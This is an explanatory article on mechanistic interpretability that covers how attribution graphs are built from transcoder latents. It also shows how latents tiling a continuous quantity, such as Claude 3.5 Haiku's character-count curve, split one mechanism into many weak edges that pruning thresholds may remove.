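# How pruning and complexity measures misjudge circuits made of many small edges

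## Attribution graphs and latents that tile a curve

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, step by step and in terms that a person can check, how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of this work on language models now looks for circuits. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature circuit as a directed graph that connects the internal features causally responsible for an output and explains how those features and the output arose.

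A raw attribution graph is too large to inspect, so researchers prune it, deleting the nodes and edges that matter least by some measure. They then score what is left for how much of the computation it covers and how simple it is. Both steps usually treat each node as a separate part of the mechanism. This works well enough when the model is handling something discrete, such as which country a city belongs to, but it is doubtful for a quantity that varies continuously, such as a temperature or a year, because several nodes may jointly encode that quantity.

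### The residual stream and sparse dictionaries

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and every component in every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at a single position. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next. Because components only add to the residual stream, its value at any layer is a sum of terms from identifiable sources, and attribution graphs depend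 on this.

The individual numbers in these vectors, and the individual neurons in an MLP, rarely stand for anything a person would recognise. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, point to superposition as one reason: a model must represent more concepts than it has neurons, and so it spreads each concept over many of them. The usual remedy is a sparse dictionary. This is a second and much simpler network that learns to express an activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a very large stock. Each entry in the stock is a latent. (Many papers say "feature" instead.)

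The best-known sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write it in two steps, which look like this with slightly simpler symbols:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation vector and f is the list of latent activations. E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f). The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises latent activity, so the trained dictionary uses few active latents on any one input. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

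An SAE describes the model's state at only one point, which isn't enough to describe a circuit. Several MLPs lie between an SAE latent in layer 3 and another in layer 8. Because MLPs are nonlinear, the first latent's effect on the second depends on what else is active, so no single number can describe it.

Transcoders avoid this problem. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. The nonlinearity is then inside the latents, each of which applies an activation function to its own input. Only addition, matrix multiplication and attention come between one latent's output and the next latent's input. Ge and colleagues (2024) had already used this property in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They noted that inserting SAEs and transcoders into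 a model makes the computation graph strictly linear for the MLPs and the information carried by attention, so a node's effect doesn't have to be approximated.

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these dictionaries with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the largest dictionaries, an average of only 88 latents were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

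### Building a graph for one prompt

Building an attribution graph starts with a replacement model, which is the original model with transcoder latents in place of its MLPs. On its own, the replacement model only roughly reproduces the original's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on varied prompts that the 18-layer model answers correctly but without great confidence, and the best replacement model matched the original's most likely next token in 50% of cases. Small reconstruction errors in early layers compound in later ones.

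To match the original model more closely, they build a *local* replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators. The attention patterns determine how much each position draws from each earlier position, and the denominators are the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each component uses it. The local replacement model holds both fixed at their recorded values and adds a correction at every position and layer, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

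With these changes, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly, but only because the corrections guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function around one point and becomes less accurate farther away. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later were fairly similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. So although an attribution graph describes the local replacement model exactly, it is still a hypothesis about how the original model works.

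The graph has four kinds of node. Embedding nodes represent the tokens of the prompt. Each latent node represents one latent at one position where it is active, so a latent active at two positions has two nodes. Error nodes represent the part of each activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Output nodes represent candidate next tokens. By default, the open-source library *circuit-tracer* includes the most probable candidates until their combined probability reaches 95%, up to a maximum of ten.

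An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t, and for a source latent its weight is

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source on this prompt and wₛₜ is the virtual weight between the two latents. The word "virtual" signals that no such number exists anywhere in the original model's parameters. Researchers compute it. If both latents are at the same position, the simplest contribution to wₛₜ is the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector, in other words the extent to which the direction that the source adds to the residual stream is one that the target is sensitive to. If they are at different positions, the source's output travels through attention heads on the way, and each head multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the frozen attention value. The virtual weight adds up all such routes from s to t, leaving out any route that passes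 through another latent. Those routes appear in the graph as paths of several edges. Embedding and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, so the weight of their edges comes from their vectors directly.

It follows that the edges into a latent account for its input completely. Before a latent applies its activation function it computes a single number, the pre-activation hₜ, which is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. The residual stream is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier latents and errors. The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, and each of those is an edge weight. Hence

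hₜ = Σₛ Aₛₜ

with the addition of a constant offset if the dictionary has one. An invented case may help. Suppose a latent receives 0.3 from a token embedding and 0.1 from an error node. It also receives edges from three earlier latents: the first has activation 2.0 and virtual weight 0.5, the second has activation 0.5 and virtual weight 1.2, and the third has activation 1.0 and virtual weight −0.4. The three edges are 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4, and the pre-activation is 0.3 + 0.1 + 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.6. The second latent has the largest virtual weight but not the largest edge, because it is only weakly active on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use an activation function, JumpReLU, that returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. If the threshold here were 1.0, the latent would be active at 1.6.

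Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally", and the graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not how the model found that earlier position. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for interpretability research, now hosts a version of circuit tracing that partly fills this gap by adding attention latents and tracing how attention patterns form.

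### Too many edges, and too many prompts

Sparse dictionaries limit the number of active latents, but the number of edges grows roughly with the square of that number. At the Haiku average of 235 active latents per token, a twelve-token prompt has 2,820 latent nodes. Each node can have an edge to any other in a later layer and at the same or a later position, which allows for about two million edges if the latents are spread evenly over layers. This rough estimate fits the statement by Ameisen and colleagues that edges can run into the millions even for short prompts.

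Nobody can read such a graph, and most of it contributes little to the output. With their default pruning settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers are still tempted to prune harder.

In the graphs described so far, the active latents, frozen attention patterns and errors all come from one prompt, so a different prompt gives a different graph. To explain a general behaviour, researchers need circuits that cover many prompts, such as the thousands that Marks and colleagues (2025) discover for whole model behaviours in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. One way to build such a circuit is to pool graphs by averaging the score of each node and edge over many prompts.

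The part of a virtual weight that runs straight through the residual stream is the same on every prompt, so it needs no averaging across prompts, but interference makes it an unreliable measure of how much one latent affects another. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so two latents that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them, and that weight never affects what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight by the average activation of the source latent, counting that activation as zero wherever the target is inactive. They call the result the expected residual attribution and liken it to averaging attribution graphs, though it leaves out effects that pass through attention. Because this type of average includes all the zeros, a latent that acts strongly but only on a narrow range of inputs will score low in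 a pooled graph, even if it scores high in the graph of every prompt on which it is active.

### A dial and ten latents

Models often don't represent continuous quantities the way sparse dictionaries assume, with one direction per concept and the amount of the concept given by the distance along it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, templated sentences in which only one thing varied, such as the day of the week, a person's age or a temperature. The activations lay along smooth, curved shapes on which neighbouring points had similar meanings, and the days of the week formed a cycle. When the researchers gradually shifted the activation from the typical point for one value to the typical point for another, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses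 the curve.

A curve or surface of this kind is called a feature manifold. Bhalla and colleagues use the term somewhat more loosely than mathematicians do, for curved, low-dimensional structures that activations appear to lie on. They leave open whether real activations satisfy the strict definition.

A dictionary of straight directions can represent a curve by using several latents, each active on a short stretch of it. Suppose a model represents the setting of a dial, from 0 to 90, and its activation vector moves along a curve as the dial turns. Ten latents cover this curve, centred on the settings 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90. Each has activation 1 at its own centre and falls linearly to zero at the neighbouring centres. When the dial is at 34, the latent centred on 30 has activation 0.6, the latent centred on 40 has activation 0.4, and the other eight are inactive. Exactly two latents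 are active at every setting except the centres, where only one is active.

In this arrangement, called a tiling, each latent responds to one stretch of the manifold, and the overlapping stretches together cover all of it. The two activations together give the exact setting, since 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34. The latent centred on 30 is not enough by itself, because its activation would also be 0.6 at a setting of 26. Bhalla and colleagues write that in real dictionaries, too, only the whole group of latents tiling a manifold carries geometric meaning.

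Training can favour tilings because they lower the sparsity penalty. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the total loss fell slightly as more latents tiled the circle, with the gains stopping only after dozens of latents. With four latents at right angles, a point halfway between two of them needs activations that add up to 1.41 for an exact reconstruction. The worst case is 1.08 with eight evenly spaced latents and 1.01 with 24. If the penalty is on the sum of activations, adding latents therefore keeps reducing it, though by less and less.

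SAEs do not always tile a manifold, however. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle, the SAEs did not tile the shape, and extra latents soon stopped helping. They consider this perhaps their most important observation, because if real manifolds have the same geometry, SAEs may use few latents to represent them, but they leave the question unresolved. Bhalla and colleagues describe an alternative to tiling called capture, in which a small, fixed group of latents spans the space containing the manifold and is active at every point. In their experiments on synthetic data, SAEs achieved capture only when the number of latents allowed to be active was about right.

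Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a real language model, and found that none of them captured manifolds compactly on average. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Individual latents responded smoothly to restricted, overlapping ranges, much as on the dial, but the tiling was messy and partly redundant, which they call dilution, so a tidy row of ten detectors is a simplification. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the final digit, which became active once every ten years, and others for the decade. These results come from SAEs, not transcoders, and from one layer of one model. However, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports that families of sparse latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku also divide up a curve,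 one that represents the number of characters in a line of text.

Suppose the model uses the dial's position to set the brightness of a lamp, which rises evenly from dark at 0 to full at 90. Moving the dial by one mark changes the brightness by a ninetieth of its range, and moving it from one latent's centre to the next changes the brightness by a ninth. This is a smooth map, a computation whose output changes gradually as a continuous input changes. The map would still be smooth if the lamp brightened slowly at first and faster later. An alarm that is silent below 50 and sounds from 50 upwards would not be a smooth map, because its output jumps at 50.

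Anyone who knew about the dial could state the lamp's mechanism in one sentence, but the mechanism looks more scattered in an attribution graph. At a setting of 34, the graph contains the latents centred on 30 and 40. At 74, it contains those centred on 70 and 80, so the two graphs share no dial latents even though the model did the same thing both times. A graph pooled over many settings contains all ten dial latents, each inactive on most of the prompts. How does a pruning rule or a score that treats each latent as a separate part behave when the latents jointly encode one quantity?

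## How one smooth map becomes many weak edges

The dial and the lamp are invented. The closest real example worked out in detail is how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in fixed-width text, such as old emails, source code or court rulings. Gurnee and colleagues first published their study of it in October 2025.

### Counting the characters in a line

A language model can't see when a line is nearly full, as a person can, because it receives only tokens, and nothing marks how many characters each one contains. To predict a line break, it has to compute the length of the current line, the usual line length in the document, and whether the next word will fit in the space left. In one of the study's prompts, lines wrap at 50 characters and the unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which doesn't fit once the space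 before it is counted, so Haiku predicts a newline.

Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed the newlines and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. They used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of 10 million latents that can each span several layers. They averaged each latent's activation at each character count and found ten latents whose average rose and fell smoothly as the count changed. Each of the ten responds to its own range of counts, and these ranges overlap and get wider at higher counts. Two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time, so ten latents can cover 150 counts, much as ten cover the dial.

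A curve underlies these latents. The researchers averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each count, which gave them 150 vectors, and looked for the directions along which those vectors differ most. Six directions account for 95% of the variance, and in the subspace they span, the vectors follow a twisting curve from low counts to high ones. A reconstruction from the ten latents alone stays close to this curve, apart from small kinks.

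A single straight direction in the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the count very well (linear regression gives an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect), but Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model still needs the curve. To keep 150 positions distinguishable along one ray, it would have to make some vectors enormously longer than others. The curve also lets certain attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, detect when the end of the line is near. These heads in effect rotate the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match when the count is slightly below the width. With a one-dimensional code, a head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would have no natural threshold at the end of the line.

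Two interventions support the claim that Haiku uses this subspace. The researchers first deleted the subspace from the activations at one early layer. This did much more damage than deleting a random subspace of the same size, but only where the next token was a newline. They also edited the aluminum prompt by replacing the average vector for the true count with the average vector for another count, at three adjacent early layers and on the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. The deletion is weaker evidence because a subspace can also contain unrelated information. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely here because the subspace is in use on so many tokens.

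The paper concludes that the latents and the curve are both valid descriptions of the same thing, but that describing it in latents carries a "complexity tax". A dictionary breaks the model into many small pieces and interactions, so an account that stops there is true but harder to understand than it needs to be. Describing the curve removed the extra complexity in this case, though it took researchers a lot of time and depended on knowing which quantity to look for. The paper describes the tax in words and doesn't measure it, but its size in edges can partly be calculated.

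### From one edge to K²

Suppose one latent has activation a and decoder direction d, and a later latent has encoder direction e. If they are at the same position, the edge between them is A = a(e·d). Now suppose a different dictionary does the same job with K latents in place of the source, each of which adds an equal part (a/K)d to the residual stream. It also has K latents in place of the target, each with encoder e/K, so that each takes up an equal part of the input. Every source now has an edge to every target, and each of these edges is

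(a/K) × (e/K)·d = A/K²

One edge with score A becomes K² edges whose scores add up to A. With K = 10, there are a hundred edges, each with a hundredth of the original score. The computation and its total effect do not change.

Real dictionaries don't have to shrink the encoders this way. If each target kept the full encoder e, the edges into it would be A/K. The other factor of K would appear downstream, because each target would contribute only 1/K of the effect on the output. A score that multiplies an edge's share of its target's input by the target's importance for the output therefore falls by a factor of K² in both cases. A score based on the raw weight alone might fall by only a factor of K.

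The derivation also assumes that the latents contribute equally. If two sources split the score 60 to 40, and two targets do the same, the four edges carry 36%, 24%, 24% and 16% of the original score, so the strongest is well above the equal share of 25%. The derivation further assumes that all contributions have the same sign. When contributions cancel, single edges can be stronger than the original score divided by K². For example, contributions of +3 and −2 add up to 1, and each is larger in magnitude than the total. Mixed signs are likely in a family like Haiku's count latents, because ten directions cannot all be at right angles in a six-dimensional space. Gurnee and colleagues found that the decoder directions of neighbouring count latents are similar, those of more distant ones point partly in opposite directions, and those of still more distant ones are similar again.

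### How many tiles are active at once

The most important assumption is that all K latents are active together. This is plainly false for Haiku's count latents, since only two or three are active at a single position in a single prompt. If the target family behaves the same way, one edge becomes four to nine edges, each with roughly a quarter to a ninth of the original score. That is a much milder effect than splitting it into a hundred edges, each with a hundredth of the score.

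The splitting can be milder still. Suppose the lamp's brightness also has ten latents, spaced like those of the dial. The simplest way to connect the two families is for each dial latent to feed only its counterpart. At a setting of 34, the graph would then contain just two edges between the families, with weights 0.6 and 0.4 if the virtual weights are 1, and a reader could easily find the mechanism.

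Something close to this happened in the linebreaking study. The attribution graph for the aluminum prompt contained two count latents on the word "called", one active at about 35 to 55 characters and the other at about 45 to 65. It also contained latents for the width of the previous line, the distance to the line's limit and the planned next word. The most influential latent in the graph was one that is active when the next word would overrun the line. Such graphs are normally pruned before anyone reads them, so the main latents evidently survived pruning. Gurnee and colleagues had first used only probes and direct edits to the activations, and had made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The latents in the graph led them to the computation, so tiling does not always hide a computation from this method.

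The graph couldn't show that the two latents on "called" belonged to a family of ten. The researchers suspected a manifold because several counting latents were often active at once with different strengths. They had also seen dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to newlines, but couldn't distinguish them by reading the texts that activated them. The differences became clear only when they tested the latents on synthetic text with known counts.

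### Where the other edges come from

If two or three tiles are active at a time, large numbers of weak edges need another explanation, and one is that a model often represents the same quantity more than once. Haiku has a rough character count after layer 0 that gets sharper over the next three layers. Five attention heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over the first two layers reach 0.97. Boundary heads also come in sets of about three, with several sets at different layers. If a dictionary has separate latents for every layer, and two tiles are active in each of five layers, then ten latents carry the same quantity on one prompt, so K = 10 is realistic even without pooling. A dictionary whose latents span several layers, like the crosscoder in this study, should reduce this repetition.

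Token positions have a similar effect, because every token in a line has its own character count and so count latents get nodes at many positions. In the aluminum graph, count latents and their edges appeared both on "called" and on the word before it, "also", so the researchers had to edit both tokens to change the model's count consistently. The graph also has families of latents for the lengths of single tokens, the width of the line and the number of characters remaining, so a simple subtraction and comparison passes through several tiled quantities in turn.

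Finer tilings can also weaken edges, though not always on a single prompt. The number of tiles active at one point is roughly the tile width divided by the distance between neighbouring centres. Each dial latent is active over 20 marks and the centres are 10 marks apart, so two are active at a time. If a wider dictionary halves both the width and the spacing, there are 19 latents instead of ten, but still only two are active at any setting, and the edges on a single prompt are as strong as before. If it halves only the spacing, four are active at once and the edges become weaker.

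Which of these happens depends on how the dictionary divides the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call a tiling "shattering" when different stretches of the manifold have almost entirely different active latents. In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap heavily. Dilution appeared in their synthetic experiments when training allowed many latents to be active per input, and they also found it in most of their Llama SAEs. Shattering leaves a few strong edges on each prompt, while dilution produces many weak ones. The two or three active latents in Haiku may therefore be a favourable case, although Bhalla and colleagues measured the number of latents needed to reconstruct a whole manifold, not the number of edges in a circuit.

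Pooling over prompts has the most dependable effect, because it weakens edges even in a perfectly tidy tiling. In the example of the dial and the lamp, with ten latents each and every setting equally common, the pooled graph has ten edges if each dial latent feeds only its counterpart. Each edge can be as strong as 1 on a single prompt, but its average over all settings, zeros included, is only one ninth, or one eighteenth for the two latents at the ends of the range, even though the mechanism is no weaker.

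Even a less tidy connection between the two families could not produce all hundred edges here. A dial latent and a brightness latent can share an edge only if both are active on the same prompt, which is true of 28 pairs: the ten counterparts and the 18 pairs one step apart. The figure of K² becomes more realistic when the output depends on a second quantity. In linebreaking, a count of 50 leaves five characters on a 55-character line and 30 characters on an 80-character line. Over a dataset with many line widths, the same count latent will therefore occur together with many different latents for the space remaining, and far more of the possible pairs will have some score. (Much of this particular comparison takes place in attention scores, where it shows up as pairs of latents and not as ordinary edges.)

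### Do wider dictionaries tile more finely?

All of this would get steadily worse if larger dictionaries kept adding tiles to the same manifolds, which can happen in a model by Michaud and colleagues. They treat training as dividing a dictionary's N latents among all the concepts in the data to minimize the total loss. They assume that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving n latents to a concept reduces its loss to n^−β. A large α means that common concepts dominate the data, and a small β means that extra tiles keep reducing the loss, but slowly.

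In the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it went. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If β is smaller than α, γ is greater than 1 and the sum of i^−γ over all concepts is finite, so the most common manifold keeps a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and its tiling gets finer in proportion to N. The number of concepts with any latent grows only as N^(1/γ). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, a dictionary ten times as wide would cover only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation with one manifold and otherwise discrete concepts, Michaud and colleagues found that 100 million latents could cover just 3 million concepts. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts covered grows in proportion to N. The formula implies that common manifolds still gain latents in this case, but more slowly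 than the dictionary grows.

Nobody knows the true values of α and β. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. They based one estimate of α on how quickly language models improve with size, which gives 0.07 or 0.34 depending on the study, but they call this method highly speculative. With those values, the dictionary would keep adding latents to its manifolds. But their SAEs did not tile the shapes whose points lay at varying distances from the centre. On those shapes, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along it.

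They also looked for signs of fine tiling in existing dictionaries. If many latents tile one curve, neighbouring latents should have nearly identical decoder directions. In Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, few latents had such close neighbours. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined more closely, those neighbours never activated. An SAE they trained on the image classifier Inception-v1 had considerably more near-identical latents, though these may have been plain duplicates.

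In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studies theoretically what an ideal dictionary looks like when the sum of the activations is penalized and the dictionary becomes extremely wide. In that limit, every ray of data, meaning every set of activation vectors that differ only in length, gets its own latent. For a curve, this would be the finest possible tiling. His proof requires N(N+1)/2 latents for N data points, or about 500 billion for a million activation vectors, and he calls this setting unrealistic. The result still shows that the training objective pushes toward finer tilings. If every point on a curve had its own latent, only one would be active at a time, so the edges on a single prompt would be as strong as they could be, while those in a pooled graph would almost vanish.

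The strength of the penalty may matter as much as the width of the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a test on small networks that had learned parity tasks, in which the right answer depends on whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. As the dictionary widened from half to 16 times the width of the network's hidden layer, the measured number of features levelled off if the penalty was strong enough and kept growing if it was weak. Parity involves no continuous quantity, so this is only indirect evidence about curves.

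The most direct evidence on a real manifold comes from Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of three sizes and found that the count latents tiled the line about equally coarsely in each, with very similar ranges that gradually widened along the line. They suggest that the start of the line acts as a fixed point that anchors the tiling, and they cite the result in reply to Michaud and colleagues, since the endless refinement does not seem to occur here. The latents also don't look like the other outcome in that model, a set of about two per dimension. In a six-dimensional subspace, that would mean about twelve latents with around six active at once, whereas Haiku has ten latents with two or three active at a time.

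It did find another kind of splitting, in which three latents all responded at about 20 to 45 characters, but one did so at every line width, another mainly in documents with long lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line. Splits like this add latents that can be active together on one prompt, so they can weaken edges even when the tiling along the count is stable. Three dictionary sizes on one manifold are also too few to establish what happens with other quantities or in much larger dictionaries.

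Changing the dictionary's basic unit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested dictionaries whose units are small blocks of directions, so that a whole curve can in principle fit inside one block. On synthetic data with 64 straight and 64 curved concepts, the best-matching block recovered a concept with an average R² of 0.77, against 0.36 for single latents of a comparable SAE. Some curves were still split between two blocks, whether the dictionary had 128, 256 or 512 blocks. The two blocks captured different dimensions of the curve, rather than different stretches of it as tiles would. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand why, but a new rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the fraction of manifolds recovered well from 0.77 to 0.90.

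### The same curve in other models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the original experiments. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same representation in models anyone can download. They tested several model families on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Most of the newer models placed newlines correctly fairly reliably, with Gemma-2-9B doing so 78% of the time and Qwen3-8B 63%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 model reached only 20% while the smaller Pythia-410m reached 64%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data do.

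In the models that did well, the average activations for successive counts again followed a smooth curve. It was more compact than Haiku's, with three directions explaining 94 to 98% of the variance, and was usually clearest in layers 3 to 6, later than in Haiku. SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B had latents with hill-shaped responses to the count. The 20 latents that varied most with position had peaks spread over nearly the whole line. In both models, the directions of the selected latents could reproduce most of the curve.

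These results make it unlikely that the tiling is specific to one company's model or dictionary. They are correlational, though, as Sinii and Balagansky say of their probes. Every document had the same line width, so the results can't show whether the latents also split by width. The researchers also didn't build circuit graphs, so nobody has measured the number of weak edges in these models.

Other ordered quantities are represented less uniformly. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. They found one-dimensional curves with tiling latents where the model can determine the quantity from the current token's identity. Where it has to combine information from several positions or extract the quantity from meaning, the representations had more dimensions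 or no coherent shape. Character counting doesn't fit this division neatly, since Haiku's count is the clearest tiled curve on record even though Haiku has to add up token lengths across a whole line.

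## What pruning thresholds do to a tiled computation

Pruning may delete a mechanism's weak edges, so that the mechanism vanishes from the graph, or it may keep so many of them that the graph is unreadable. Which happens depends largely on the pruning rule.

### Three pruning rules

An absolute threshold drops every node or edge whose score is below a fixed value. Marks and colleagues used one in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). According to a review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they used a linear approximation to estimate how much intervening on each node would change a task metric, then thresholded the estimates to get a sparse graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops every edge whose weight is smaller in magnitude than a constant ε. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a fixed cutoff to graphs that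 connect whole hidden states instead of latents.

A fixed-number rule ranks items by score and keeps the top K, however high or low those scores are. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which works with cross-layer transcoders, focuses on circuits of at most 200 latents so that people can interpret them.

A cumulative threshold also ranks the items, but keeps the highest-scoring ones until together they make up a set share of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues prune this way, keeping nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and then edges that account for about 98% of what remains. They call these values arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to preserve important paths while making graphs small enough to interpret.

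Many pipelines combine the rules. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential latent nodes, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory, and prunes by influence to produce graphs for viewing. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph outward from the most influential nodes and stop at a target number. A latent may therefore have to pass several cuts to appear in the graph that researchers examine.

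### How the cumulative rule measures influence

The ranking needs a score for each node, and a node can affect the output through many paths. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that the inputs to every node add up to 1.

In the earlier example, the latent with a pre-activation of 1.6 had incoming edges of 0.3, 0.1, 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4. Their absolute values add up to 2.4, so the strongest edge supplies 1.0/2.4, or 42%, of the unsigned input. The negative edge supplies 17%, the same as if it were positive.

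The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If this latent supplies half the unsigned input to the output, the path from its strongest source through the latent to the output has a strength of 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21. If the same source also supplies 10% of the output's input through a direct edge, its influence through both routes is 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.31.

Matrix algebra does this for all nodes and paths at once. Let A be the matrix of shares, with one row for each target and one column for each source. A contains all paths of one edge, A² contains all paths of two edges, and so on. Attribution graphs have no loops, so this series ends, and its sum is

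B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of B is the total strength of all paths from one node to another. A node's logit influence is its entry for each candidate output token, weighted by the probability of that token and added up.

The algorithm sorts the nodes by logit influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones as long as their running total does not exceed 80% of the sum over all nodes. This sum is usually greater than 1, because a path through four latents counts toward the influence of all four. The 80% is therefore a share of the summed influence, not of the output.

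The algorithm then recalculates influence on the smaller graph and scores each edge by multiplying its share of its target's input by the target's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total edge score. Ameisen and colleagues report that the two steps typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Most of the reduction in edges probably comes from deleting nodes. If edges were spread evenly, a tenfold reduction in nodes would reduce edges about 100-fold, leaving about a fivefold reduction for the edge step.

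Logit influence is a reasonable guide to which single latents matter. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every latent in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the change better than the latent's direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the latent's activation. But because this test removes one latent at a time, it can't show how much a family of latents matters as a whole.

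### Splitting a mechanism changes what survives

Two invented graphs show how the rules treat a mechanism that a dictionary has split into several latents. Influence is a share of the total, and the influences of a mechanism's parts always add up to that of the whole mechanism.

In one graph, eight nodes each hold 0.10 of the influence and one mechanism holds the remaining 0.20. If a single latent represents the mechanism, it ranks first, and the 80% cut keeps it along with six of the other nodes. If 20 latents represent the same mechanism, each holds 0.01 and they rank last. The eight other nodes already hold exactly 80%, so the cut removes all 20 latents, and the pruned graph omits the mechanism with the most influence.

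The cut would remove all the latents even if there were three instead of twenty, because each would hold 0.067, still less than any other node. So pruning could remove even the two or three tiles that are active at a time in Haiku, if everything else in the graph were stronger than a single tile.

In the other graph, five nodes hold 0.12 each and a mechanism holds 0.40. The table shows how many nodes each rule keeps when one, four or forty equal latents represent the mechanism.

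| Rule | One latent of 0.40 | Four latents of 0.10 | Forty latents of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative threshold of 80% | 4 nodes, with the whole mechanism | 7 nodes, with half the mechanism | 25 nodes, with half the mechanism |
| Absolute threshold of 0.02 | 6 nodes, with the whole mechanism | 9 nodes, with the whole mechanism | 5 nodes, with none of the mechanism |
| Fixed number of 5 | 5 nodes, with the whole mechanism | 5 nodes, with none of the mechanism | 5 nodes, with none of the mechanism |

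The absolute threshold works well until the mechanism's parts fall below the cutoff. It then deletes all of them at once, although together they are more than three times as strong as anything left in the graph. The fixed-number rule already drops the mechanism when it has four parts, because each part is slightly weaker than each of the five competitors. A larger budget would recover some of the mechanism; with room for ten nodes, for example, the graph would contain five of the forty latents.

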